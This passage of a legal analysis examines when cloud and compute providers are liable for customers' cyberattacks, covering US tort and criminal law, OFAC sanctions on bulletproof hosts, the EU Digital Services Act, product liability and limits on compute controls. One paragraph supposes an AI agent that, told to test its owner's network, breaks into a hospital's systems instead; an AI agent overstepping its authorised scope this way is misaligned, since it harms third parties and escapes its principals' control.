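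Section 230 therefore seems a good defense to a claim that the provider failed to filter an attack, but a poor one to a claim that it failed to identify the customer. The U.S. Supreme Court has not settled the statute's scope. In *Gonzalez v. Google LLC* (2023), decided the same day as *Taamneh*, the Court declined to interpret the statute because the underlying claims looked too weak.

### Changing the facts

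Suppose a security company emails the provider a week before the attack, with logs that show this account probing the networks of three hospitals. If nobody reads the email, the provider still lacks actual knowledge, so an aiding-and-abetting claim remains unlikely to succeed. But a negligence claim becomes much stronger, because the provider now has reason to foresee this crime by this customer, and its contract almost certainly lets it suspend the account.

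If a manager reads the report and keeps the account open because it brings in $48,000 a day, the provider begins to resemble the pharmacy in *Direct Sales*, though it has not promoted the crime. Sotomayor's concurrence would help the hospital here, because Cox's knowledge was incomplete when many people shared one connection, whereas a rented cluster usually has one tenant. The provider could answer that it knew only an account number and a false name, but that seems a weak reply, since it could stop the attack without knowing who was behind it. Negligent entrustment would also fit well, because the provider kept supplying someone it had reason to think dangerous.

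There is one strong example of liability for a company that rents out servers and ignores warnings. In *Louis Vuitton v. Akanoc Solutions* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld a $10.8 million award against web hosts that had kept serving Chinese sellers of counterfeit handbags after repeated notices. Most of the award was for trademark infringement, where a supplier can be liable if it continues to serve someone it knows or has reason to know is infringing. The copyright part is hard to reconcile with *Cox*, and Cotropia and Gibson warn that *Cox* may unsettle the rest of intellectual property law.

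If a know-your-customer (KYC) rule had required an identity check and the provider skipped it, many states would treat the violation as negligence in itself, provided the legislature meant the rule to protect people like the hospital from this kind of harm. A check under Trump's 2021 order, which was aimed at foreign hackers renting American servers, would meet that condition, at least if the customer was foreign. A check meant to keep computing power from China's military probably would not. The violation would do little to support the aiding claim, because a provider that skipped the check would still not know about the misuse.

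**Suppose the provider's engineers also tuned the model** at the customer's request, using a collection of working exploits. The provider has then given the customer the special treatment that was missing in *Taamneh*. It has also acted itself, so the argument about controlling third parties is much weaker. Section 230 is a weaker defense too, because a company that helps develop information is no longer just passing on someone else's. The hospital could also argue that the tuned model is a defective product.

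The provider's best remaining argument is that security companies request the same work to test their clients' defenses, so the service has a substantial lawful use. The engineers may also have believed the customer's story, though a jury would want to know what they asked before starting the work.

Suppose an honest customer tells an AI agent to test the customer's own network, but the agent breaks into a hospital's network instead. A claim against the provider for aiding and abetting would largely fail, because it requires a wrongdoer whom the provider assisted. The law does not treat software as a person, and the customer did not intend a break-in. In negligence, the provider can no longer argue that a criminal's intervening act caused the harm, but it can argue that it had even less warning than it would have had with a criminal customer.

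The customer is now easier to find and sue, so the hospital has less need to sue the provider, but it may still face a gap in the law. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that the White House wants lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, while experts say US law may not cover rogue agents. Senator Josh Hawley has argued for new rules, which puts him at odds with the White House and much of his party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

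Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A company that only rents out chips is not a developer and would probably count as an operator only if a court read that word very broadly.

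### Who bears the loss under the contract

Cloud contracts usually forbid illegal use, let the provider suspend an account, and require the customer to indemnify the provider (repay it for losses caused by the customer's conduct). They also tend to exclude indirect losses and cap the provider's liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. In this case the cap would be about $1 million.

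None of this binds the hospital, which signed nothing. The indemnity is also worthless, because the only party that promised it used a false name. A provider that wants protection needs something it can collect from, such as a large deposit, proof of insurance, or a guarantee from a parent company it has checked. Asking for a guarantee would also be a reasonable way to check the customer's identity.

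Contracts to cover losses work better between companies that can pay. If the customer came through a reseller, the provider can require the reseller to verify users and to cover losses from those it fails to verify. A provider that leases its chips or building may have to make similar promises to the lessor. Not dealing directly with the customer also helps a company in court, just as selling through independent distributors helped the gun makers in *Smith & Wesson*.

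The result changes if the hospital stores its records with the same provider. The hospital has then signed the standard terms, and the provider will argue that the cap applies. The hospital can reply that its claim concerns another customer's rental, not the storage service. Much would depend on whether the cap covers all claims between the two parties or only those arising from the storage service.

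Insurance may not cover the losses. Since 2023, the Lloyd's insurance market has required its standalone cyber policies to exclude losses from certain state-backed attacks, and when a customer has vanished, it may be unclear whether a state was involved.

The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would void contract terms that make deployers or users waive their rights against an AI developer or that unreasonably limit the developer's liability, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. If the developer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, a deployer may be held liable in its place. A company renting chips to a deployer of a foreign open-weight model would therefore want to be sure that it didn't count as a deployer itself.

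### Proposals to change the rule

One approach would put the loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply, an idea the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). In the hospital case, that could well be the provider, the only honest party that dealt with the customer. It could have asked for real documents and shut the machines down in minutes. The main objection is that the party who could have prevented the loss most cheaply changes from case to case. If the attack exploited a flaw the hospital had left unpatched for a year, the hospital could have stopped it for less. Nobody would know in advance who had to pay, so every party might buy insurance against the same loss.

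Strict liability with compulsory insurance would avoid arguments about fault. The hospital would have to prove only that the attack ran on the provider's chips, and insurers would charge careless providers more. Congress did something similar for nuclear power in 1957, requiring operators to carry insurance and capping their total liability. But insurers would struggle to set premiums for computing providers because they don't have the claims history to estimate how often rentals lead to losses. If one rental in 50,000 led to a $20 million loss, the fair premium would be $400 per rental, but at one in 500 it would be $40,000. Honest customers would pay the premium, and the provider would be liable for crimes it had no realistic way to detect.

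A third group would protect providers that check their customers. A company would be immune if it verified customers' identity and ownership, kept records and acted on specific abuse reports. Otherwise, courts would decide whether it was liable. Providers would then know clearly what they had to do. Lawmakers have proposed similar protections for AI developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would offer them a conditional shield in exchange for disclosures about training, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would shield frontier developers that publish safety documents and have not caused harm intentionally or recklessly.

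A safe harbor is worth little to a company that faces no liability without it. This problem is more serious than the usual worry, which is that companies will complete the required steps and stop thinking about the risks. In 1998, Congress gave internet providers a safe harbor from copyright suits if they terminated repeat infringers. Justice Sotomayor objected in *Cox* that the majority had made this safe harbor obsolete, because a provider that does nothing is now just as safe. The same would happen to a safe harbor for compute providers if courts held that they owe strangers no duty, and few would pay for the checks needed to qualify.

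The last option is to exempt providers altogether. Supporters can argue that computing power is a general-purpose utility, that providers should not be reading customers' work, and that victims should sue the wrongdoer. Congress gave car-rental companies a narrower exemption in 2005. They are not automatically liable for their customers' accidents, but they remain liable for their own negligence. A complete exemption would protect computing providers even when they were negligent, for example if they read a report of abuse and kept selling to the customer for another week.

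The best approach is probably to require companies to take reasonable care over who rents their large clusters, with a safe harbor for those that make the checks. The checks would cost little compared with a $1 million rental, and small accounts would not need them. They would not have protected the hospital from a customer with excellent forgeries, and in that case the hospital or its insurer would still bear the loss.

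Congress is mostly considering liability for parties other than cluster operators. The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability to AI systems and let private parties sue their developers, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. The bill defines an AI system as any "software, data system, application, tool, or utility" that can make or facilitate predictions or decisions. A plaintiff could argue that a cluster is a "utility", but the rest of the list suggests that the definition is meant for software. The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would impose a duty of care on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The draft would also change Section 230.

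The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced the outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require frontier labs to adopt safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations. Those duties would apply to companies that develop the models, not to companies that only rent out chips.

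Jacobs describes the proposal as "a floor – not a ceiling", so a state could still make providers liable. A Senate draft from September would instead override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That override could bar the hospital's negligence claim if the final wording covered ordinary tort law as well as statutes written for AI.

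## Criminal law, sanctions and European hosting rules

A compute provider that carelessly rents chips to a hacker may have to pay damages, but it has probably not committed a crime. American prosecutors generally have to prove that someone at the company knew what the customer was doing, and often that that person meant to help. Under sanctions law, however, the Treasury Department can fine a provider for unknowingly serving a blocked customer, and it can shut a foreign provider out of the American economy without first going to court.

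### When renting out chips is a crime

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes people who break into computers or deliberately damage them. A provider whose customer attacks a hospital has done neither, so prosecutors would have to charge it as an accomplice. Accomplice liability is easier for prosecutors to use than for the hospital in a lawsuit, because 18 U.S.C. § 2 punishes anyone who aids a federal crime as if they had committed it. Section 230 does not protect the provider from a federal criminal charge.

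An accomplice must do something that furthers the crime and must intend the crime to succeed. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this criminal test in a civil suit, *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico*, and repeated Judge Learned Hand's 1938 formula that an accomplice joins in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". In 1940 Hand's court overturned the conspiracy convictions of dealers who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers, because knowing what the buyers were making was not enough to convict them. Computing power is a similar product because both criminals and many honest customers need it.

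The law is less clear when a provider knows which customer is the criminal. In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Court imagined a gun-store owner who knowingly sells to a criminal without caring what he does with the gun, and declined to decide whether the owner would be an accomplice. In *Smith & Wesson*, it doubted that supplying known rogue dealers on the same terms as everyone else could ever be aiding and abetting. A manager who reads an abuse report and leaves the account open is in much the same position as the gun-store owner. Prosecutors would look for something more, such as a special discount or advice on avoiding detection. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), starts from the concern that companies have no incentive to reduce harm to others if causing it is profitable.

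In a Michigan case in 2021, four men pleaded guilty to a racketeering conspiracy for running a hosting service for malware. Prosecutors had evidence that whenever security companies blocked a customer's address, the service moved the customer to a new one registered under a false name. The founder got five years in prison.

Courts treat willful blindness as knowledge, but carelessness falls well short of it. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a defendant is willfully blind only if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A provider that accepted forged papers after only a glance did neither.

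The laws against supporting terrorism apply to those who knowingly provide support, even if they don't want an attack to succeed. Section 2339B of the criminal code forbids anyone to give "material support" to a group on the State Department's list of foreign terrorist organizations. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Material Support* describes the term as covering any service or property, so it would include rented chips. The provider must know that the group is on the list or engages in terrorism, but it need not know what the chips are for. Knowingly renting chips to Islamic State would be a crime even if the group used them only to translate leaflets. The U.S. Code's *Providing material support or resources to designated foreign terrorist organizations* sets a maximum sentence of 20 years, or life if someone dies as a result.

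Section 2339A covers support that the provider knows or intends someone will use for any of a long list of crimes, whether or not a terrorist group is involved. The list includes deliberately damaging a computer in a way that impairs a patient's medical care. A manager who understands from an abuse report that a customer is about to shut down a hospital's systems may therefore face more legal risk under § 2339A than as an ordinary accomplice. No prosecutor is known to have used the statute this way against a commercial cloud company.

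State law can be even stricter. In New York, a person commits "criminal facilitation" if they think they are probably aiding someone who intends a crime, and they provide the means for what turns out to be a felony.

| Law | What the government must prove about the provider's state of mind | Usual maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Aiding a federal crime | Intended to help it succeed | Same as for the main offender |
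| § 2339A | Knew or intended that the customer would use the chips for a listed crime | 15 years |
| § 2339B | Knew the group was on the list or engaged in terrorism | 20 years |
| New York facilitation, basic offense | Believed it was probably aiding someone who intended a crime | Under a year |
| Federal sanctions, civil penalty | Nothing | Fine |

A provider that believed a false cover story is not guilty of any of the four crimes in the table. It is also not criminally liable under sanctions and export law, because prosecutors must prove willfulness.

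### Sanctions on the customer

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury, publishes a list of people and companies whose property Americans must freeze and to whom they may not supply goods or services. The restrictions also cover any company in which listed people together own at least 50%, even if OFAC has never named it. If one listed investor owns 30% of a Dubai start-up and another owns 25%, a provider in Virginia may not rent chips to it, because their combined stake is 55%.

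OFAC can impose a civil penalty without proving fault. The maximum per violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so an unlawful $1 million rental could lead to a $2 million penalty. OFAC's guidelines set much lower penalties for honest mistakes. The starting figure for the same rental would be about $189,000 if the provider itself reported the rental, OFAC did not consider the case egregious, and OFAC counted the rental as one violation.

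Microsoft's 2023 settlement shows how a company can violate sanctions without meaning to. Microsoft paid OFAC about $3 million after supplying software and services to blocked companies and to customers in places such as Crimea. The company sold partly through resellers and did not always learn who the final customer was, and its screening missed some names written in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. A compute provider that sells through resellers has the same problem.

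### Sanctions on the host

Governments can also put the provider itself on a sanctions list. The closest precedents involve "bulletproof" hosts, which rent servers and internet addresses to criminals and help them resist the police. The three main cases in 2025 all concerned Russian companies.

The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February 2025. According to Willkie's *United States, United Kingdom and Australia impose joint sanctions* (2025), OFAC accused Zservers of leasing internet addresses to affiliates of the ransomware group LockBit, who used them to launch attacks. Tech Monitor reports that in 2022 Canadian authorities found one affiliate controlling malware from a Zservers address.

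In July OFAC sanctioned Aeza Group and four of its leaders. Aeza had hosted ransomware, a Russian drug market and programs that steal passwords. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* gives the legal ground for listing Aeza: it was "responsible or complicit in" cyber-enabled activities that threaten the United States and involve stealing data or money.

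The three governments sanctioned Media Land in November, accusing it of serving LockBit and two other ransomware groups. The Treasury added that attackers had used its services to flood American critical infrastructure with traffic. The Record reports that one of the people sanctioned allegedly collected customers' payments and coordinated services with cybercriminals. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Aeza had kept operating through a British front company, Hypercore, which the United States and Britain sanctioned the same day. A provider that screens only for the name "Aeza" would have missed Hypercore.

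According to the governments that sanctioned them, these companies sold protection from the police along with their servers. *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* (UK National Crime Agency, 2025) describes the product as a digital "safe haven". An ordinary cloud company forbids illegal use, answers court orders and closes accounts when it finds abuse, and it looks very different from Media Land even if it does those things slowly or badly.

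In July 2026 OFAC sanctioned First VPN Service, which rented servers and hid customers' locations, for providing support or "goods or services" to ransomware attacks. This ground for sanctions does not mention knowledge or intent, so it could cover a foreign provider that unknowingly rented chips for an attack. Such a provider's main protections are the Treasury's discretion over whom to sanction and court review, which is deferential.

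The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans* alleges much more than carelessness by First VPN. It says the company had advertised on criminal forums since 2014, promising to keep no logs and to refuse police requests. Its administrator used false identities to buy infrastructure from companies that might otherwise have turned him away. If he deceived an American supplier again after the sanctions listing, that supplier could face a penalty even though it was not at fault.

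Autistici/Inventati, an Italian nonprofit that hosted email and blogs for activists, is a harder case. The United States sanctioned it in August 2026 under Executive Order 13224, a 2001 antiterrorism order. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Takes Action Against Violent Far-Left Terrorist Networks* alleges that it supplied hosting and encrypted email to violent groups, including the Kurdistan Workers' Party, and accepted only customers who shared its politics. The collective rejects that description of its work. The listing did not make it a foreign terrorist organization, a status that JURIST's *US Treasury sanctions Palestine Action, two other groups over alleged terrorism ties* (2026) distinguishes from sanctions. Renting it a server is therefore a sanctions violation but not a crime under § 2339B.

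Coin Center, an advocacy group for cryptocurrency and privacy, argues that the designation comes close to the legal limits, because Congress barred the President from using sanctions powers to block "information or informational materials". It would consider the government's case much stronger if administrators had configured systems for a known attack. A cluster operator would find this exemption harder to use than a blog host would, because the operator's customers buy computing power and may never publish anything.

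The sanctions also took effect in Europe, without any European order. PayPal suspended the collective's account the next day, and the collective's .org address stopped working the day after that. An Italian bank criticized the designation but froze the collective's account within a week, because foreign banks that deal with such a group can face sanctions themselves. The Next Web's *Italian hosting collective Autistici/Inventati is shutting down after a US terrorist designation* reports that Italy's interior ministry said it had no obligation to apply US sanctions. The collective announced its closure eleven days after the listing. A European cluster operator would have even more to lose, because it also depends on American chips.

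### Europe's exemption for hosts

In the CyberBunker case, a German court had to decide how much a host must know about its customers' crimes to be guilty of aiding them. The defendants ran servers in a former NATO bunker and accepted almost any customer, including drug markets. In 2021 the court convicted them of forming a criminal organization but acquitted them of aiding some 249,000 offenses by customers, because prosecutors had not proved that they knew about the individual crimes. Germany's highest criminal court upheld the result in 2023. The defendants had designed their business for criminals, so the conviction poses little risk to ordinary providers, and the acquittal offers them some reassurance.

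For most other claims over what customers do, the Digital Services Act of 2022 limits the liability that national law would otherwise impose on providers in the European Union. How much it limits that liability depends on the service. The Act doesn't itself make providers liable for what their customers do.

A "mere conduit", such as an internet access company, is exempt from liability if it does not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter the information in it. A host, which stores information for customers, is exempt if it does not know about illegal activity or content and, in a claim for damages, does not know facts that make the illegality apparent. If it learns of either, it stays exempt only if it quickly removes the material or disables access to it.

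Hosts must provide a way for people to report illegal content. A report counts as knowledge if a careful provider could recognize the illegality without a detailed legal examination. An email with logs showing an account attacking three hospitals would probably meet that standard, but a bare complaint that "someone on your network is hacking us" would not. A host that suspects a crime threatening someone's life or safety must also tell the police promptly.

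Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty on providers to monitor the information they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. A member state therefore could not order every cloud company to inspect all its customers' training runs. It could probably still require identity checks, which do not involve customers' files. Requiring providers to flag unusually heavy chip use is more doubtful, because a duty to search billing records for signs of crime might fall under the ban. The ban does not stop providers from investigating voluntarily, and those that do so in good faith keep their exemption from liability.

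### Whether processing is hosting

The Act defines hosting as "the storage of information provided by, and at the request of," a customer. A typical cloud rental fits this definition reasonably well, because the provider's disks hold the customer's programs, training data and model weights. The preamble lists cloud computing as an example of hosting, but whether a particular service qualifies depends on how it works technically.

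A customer might instead keep its files in another country and send data to 1,000 rented H100s, which hold each batch in memory only while they process it. The provider could argue that memory is storage and that the Act sets no minimum period. That stretches the definition, because the customer is paying for calculation and the storage is incidental. The provider could not easily call itself a conduit either, because its chips are meant to transform the data.

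It is also unclear whether the hosting exemption covers output. If the chips generate attack code, the customer supplied the model and the instructions, but nobody gave the provider that code to store. The provider can reply that the exemption also covers illegal "activity", which suggests that European legislators wanted to protect hosts from more than claims over stored files.

A court would probably treat an ordinary cloud package as one hosting service, since exempting the disks but not the processors would leave little of the protection. This is much less certain for a cluster with no lasting storage, and the EU's Court of Justice does not appear to have decided the point. A provider whose engineers tune the customer's model has a weaker claim to the exemption either way, because the Court of Justice held in *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) that a host loses the exemption if it plays an active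 role that gives it knowledge of, or control over, the customer's data.

### Defective products and the withdrawn AI directive

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives victims in Europe one claim that does not require fault. It covers products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while older products stay under the 1985 directive. The new definition of a product includes software, whether installed or accessed through the cloud. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

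The directive is little help to a hospital attacked by a provider's customer. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property, or lost data. Property and data used only for professional purposes are excluded. A patient could bring a claim but would face the same obstacles as under American product law, because the chips were not defective and renting them out is a service.

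A compute provider is a more plausible defendant when its own system fails. Suppose a diagnostic program runs permanently on a rented cluster in Frankfurt, and a bug in the provider's software sends one patient's results to another, so a doctor gives the wrong treatment. The patient can sue the program's manufacturer and may also be able to sue the provider, because the directive treats some digital services as components of a product. The product must need the service to perform one of its functions, and the manufacturer must have integrated the service or agreed to its integration. The provider's service seems to meet both conditions.

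The provider's best argument would be to compare itself to an internet access company, which the directive's preamble excludes from this category because manufacturers do not control it. The comparison is weak if the manufacturer chose the cluster and the cluster carries out the diagnosis, but it is stronger if the provider supplied only bare machines and had no software in the chain that failed.

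If the patient wins, the provider cannot rely on the liability cap in its cloud contract, because the directive forbids contracts from limiting this liability. Courts can also order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The provider could be liable even if a hacker exploited the defect, because a third party's contribution does not reduce the provider's liability to the patient.

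In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have allowed courts to order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have made some claims easier to prove, but it would not have required compute providers to check their customers.

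National law still governs those questions. German law generally does not compensate purely financial loss caused by negligence, while French law starts from the broader rule that anyone whose fault causes damage must repair it. Under EU rules, the law of the country where the damage occurs usually applies. If a customer used a Frankfurt cluster to shut down a hospital in Lyon, French law would normally govern the hospital's claim, and the German provider could be liable for losses that a hospital in Munich could not recover.

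## Legal limits on controlling compute

Companies that object to controls on computing power have several legal arguments, most of them untested. Montana has a statute protecting the use of computers, and some of its supporters argue that computing is a form of speech. Exporters can also argue that BIS has exceeded its powers, but courts seldom agree, partly because Congress exempted export controls from the usual judicial review.

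### State rights to compute

Montana's governor signed SB 212, the *Right to Compute Act* (Montana Legislature, 2025), on 16 April 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The act requires state and local restrictions on owning or using "computational resources" for lawful purposes to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". Lawyers call this test strict scrutiny, and government restrictions usually fail it.

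The act applies to laws, ordinances, permits and administrative practices, and its definition of computational resources covers almost anything that handles data. A county that capped the number of accelerators in a data center would have to justify the cap. The county could regulate noise more easily, because the act lists preventing nuisances from data-center buildings as a compelling interest.

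The Montana act applies only to restrictions that infringe "citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", so an owner may first have to prove that such a right is at stake. The legislature can also override the act. If it later passed a customer check like the one in California's SB 1047, the newer statute would prevail unless a court found that the state constitution itself protects computing. The act therefore mainly constrains agencies and local governments. It would do little to help a provider sued over a customer's attack on a hospital, because hacking is not a lawful purpose.

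Under Montana's act, anyone who uses a critical AI system to control critical infrastructure must write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard. This duty begins after deployment and has no deadline, and a plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies it. A system is "critical" if it makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. An earlier draft would have required the operator to be able to disable the system, but legislators removed that requirement.

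Montana's appears to be the only such statute in force. FastDemocracy's *relative to the right to compute* (2025) records that New Hampshire's House passed a similar bill on 11 March 2026. NetChoice, a technology trade group, supported the bill in its testimony, *New Hampshire HB 1124, The Right to Compute Act* (2026), arguing that it would set a strict scrutiny standard while still allowing rules against fraud and deepfakes. The bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). In January the House had voted down a constitutional amendment, listed in LegiList's *CACR 6* (2025), providing that the right to use computation resources "shall not be infringed".

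An Ohio committee approved an amended bill in June 2026, but the Ohio House's *House Bill 392* page still showed no vote by the full House in August. According to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the original version applied strict scrutiny to any restriction on lawful use or possession. An owner would therefore not have had to show first that a fundamental right was at stake, as Montana's act requires.

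### Conflicts between state and federal law

Montana's act cannot stop BIS from requiring an export license. It covers only state and local bodies and disclaims any effect on federal law, and even without those clauses, valid federal law would prevail under the US Constitution. A company in Billings that wants to ship used H100s to Shenzhen needs the same license as one in Virginia. If Congress required compute providers to identify their customers, that duty would apply in Montana too. The state could not obstruct federal agents enforcing it, but it could refuse to lend its own officials, because the Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that Congress cannot force state officials to enforce federal law.

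Federal law may preempt state controls on compute that are stricter than the federal government's. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a Massachusetts law that penalized companies doing business in Burma when they bid for state contracts, because it interfered with the flexible powers over Burma sanctions that Congress had given the President. A provider could make the same argument if California banned data centers in the state from renting to Chinese-owned companies while BIS still allowed it. A state law requiring identity checks on all large customers would be more likely to survive a challenge, because it doesn't single out any country and a provider can obey both it and the EAR. No court appears to have ruled on either kind of law for compute.

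### From code to computing

Schmauch's *Groundbreaking 'Right to Compute' legislation signed into law*, an announcement from Montana's Senate Republicans, includes the claim that "Computation is speech". The argument comes from two lawsuits over encryption. The United States once required a license to export encryption source code.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program but needed a government license. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of federal appeals judges in California held, by two votes to one, that the license requirement was an unconstitutional restraint on speech, partly because officials had almost unlimited discretion and applicants had no prompt way to reach a court. The full appeals court then agreed to rehear the case, so the ruling no longer counted as precedent. The government relaxed its rules, and the case ended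 without another decision on whether the requirement was constitutional.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Peter Junger, a law professor in the state, had wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The court did not strike down the export rules, and it said that courts weighing the government's interest in regulating code should also consider what the code can do.

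To get from these cases to a right to use a cluster, a lawyer has to take several more steps:

| Step | Closest authority | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Source code is speech | *Junger* | Decided by a federal appeals court |
| Model weights are like source code | None directly on point | Argued |
| Running a program is speech | *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) mostly points the other way | Argued |
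| Restricting the machines restricts the speech | *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota* (1983), on a tax on ink and paper | Decided for newspapers, argued for chips |

The free-speech argument against controlling compute is weakest where it moves from writing a program to running it. Programmers can learn from reading source code, but nobody learns anything from an accelerator multiplying numbers. In *Corley*, a federal appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but still upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

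A better First Amendment argument is that a cluster resembles a printing press because people read what a chatbot writes. In 1983, the Supreme Court struck down Minnesota's tax on the paper and ink that large newspapers used. But that tax applied only to the press, whereas the chip controls apply equally to a cluster that forecasts the weather. The judge in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* also declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

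Even if computing counts as speech, courts usually apply a milder test than strict scrutiny to a rule that doesn't depend on what people say with it. The government must show an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and must not restrict substantially more speech than it needs to. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that the First Amendment applied and unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or close it in the United States. The Court accepted the government's interest in keeping Americans' data from China. A challenger could argue that § 744.24, the control on remote access, favors some content because it exempts commercial recommender systems. BIS would reply that the rule distinguishes between uses of a chip, not between messages, and that reply seems right.

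The companies that the rule affects most cannot make a First Amendment argument. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, which excludes both a tenant in Shenzhen and its data center in Osaka. If the government forbade an American researcher to publish a model's weights, the researcher would have a far stronger case. No one needed to bring such a case against BIS's 2025 control because it did not cover published weights.

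### How far courts can review BIS rules

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) normally makes agencies invite comments before they adopt a rule and lets courts set aside arbitrary decisions. *50 U.S.C. § 4821* exempts most export-control functions from both provisions. BIS could therefore put the November rule into force the day it was published and take comments afterwards. A data center operator also cannot use the APA to challenge the 12 million TPP limit in court as arbitrary.

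In 2021, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from designating Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a company linked to China's military. The judge applied the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) and found the evidence thin. If the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had put Xiaomi on the Entity List on the same evidence, Xiaomi could not have challenged the listing under the APA.

A company can still sue on the ground that BIS acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but the Supreme Court called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025). Changji Esquel, which ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, sued on this ground after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor. It argued that the Export Control Reform Act did not allow listings for human rights abuses. Katsas (2022), writing for the federal appeals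 court in Washington, required the company to show that the agency had violated a clear and mandatory legal limit. The court upheld the refusal of an injunction, as MLex's *US appeals court rejects injunction in Changji Esquel Textile case* (2022) reported. FedEx's challenge to strict liability for carriers failed under the same demanding standard that month, in an opinion by Millett (2022).

*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) changes less for export controls than for most fields. The Supreme Court ended four decades of deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes and told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means. But it relied on § 706 of the APA, which does not apply to export controls. A company can argue that the Constitution gives judges the same duty, but it would still have to show that BIS was plainly wrong, which is harder than showing that another reading is better.

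Moloney (2025) worries that the rollback of agency power threatens agencies such as BIS that depend on broad terms like "national security". The exemption makes that danger look modest for now. Moloney argues more persuasively that Entity List decisions often lack transparency, take a long time and receive little judicial review.

Suppose an Osaka data center sues for a ruling that renting capacity to a Chinese tenant is not an in-country transfer. Because the statute supports either reading, the data center would probably lose, and the court would not have to decide which reading is better. It could then remain unclear for years whether export law covers rented capacity.

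A data center operator would have a better chance of defeating the government's interpretation of the law as a criminal defendant. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Abramski v. United States* (2014) that judges owe no deference to the government's reading of a criminal statute. Judges also resolve serious doubts about the statute's meaning in the defendant's favor. BIS can avoid review by a criminal court by refusing licenses instead of seeking a prosecution.

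BIS must offer a formal hearing to impose a civil fine. A company could also demand a jury trial, citing *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury when the regulator seeks a fine. BIS could answer that Congress has long let agencies decide some matters of foreign trade, such as tariffs. No court appears to have settled whether the right to a jury applies to export penalties.

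Plaintiffs can also bring constitutional claims despite the exemption, but only if they have a constitutional right to assert. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it before the President made it sell its Oregon wind-farm projects. That right came from the company's property in the United States. A foreign data center operator without American property would struggle to claim it.

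Judges also tend to defer to the executive on what threatens national security, though not always. In August 2026, a California judge ruled that the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in retaliation for the company's public criticism and had no credible threat to cite, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. The next month, a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in citing national security, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither case concerns exports, but the Washington court also heard the *Changji Esquel* and FedEx appeals and would probably hear a challenge to the chip rules.

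### The lawsuit over Anthropic's models

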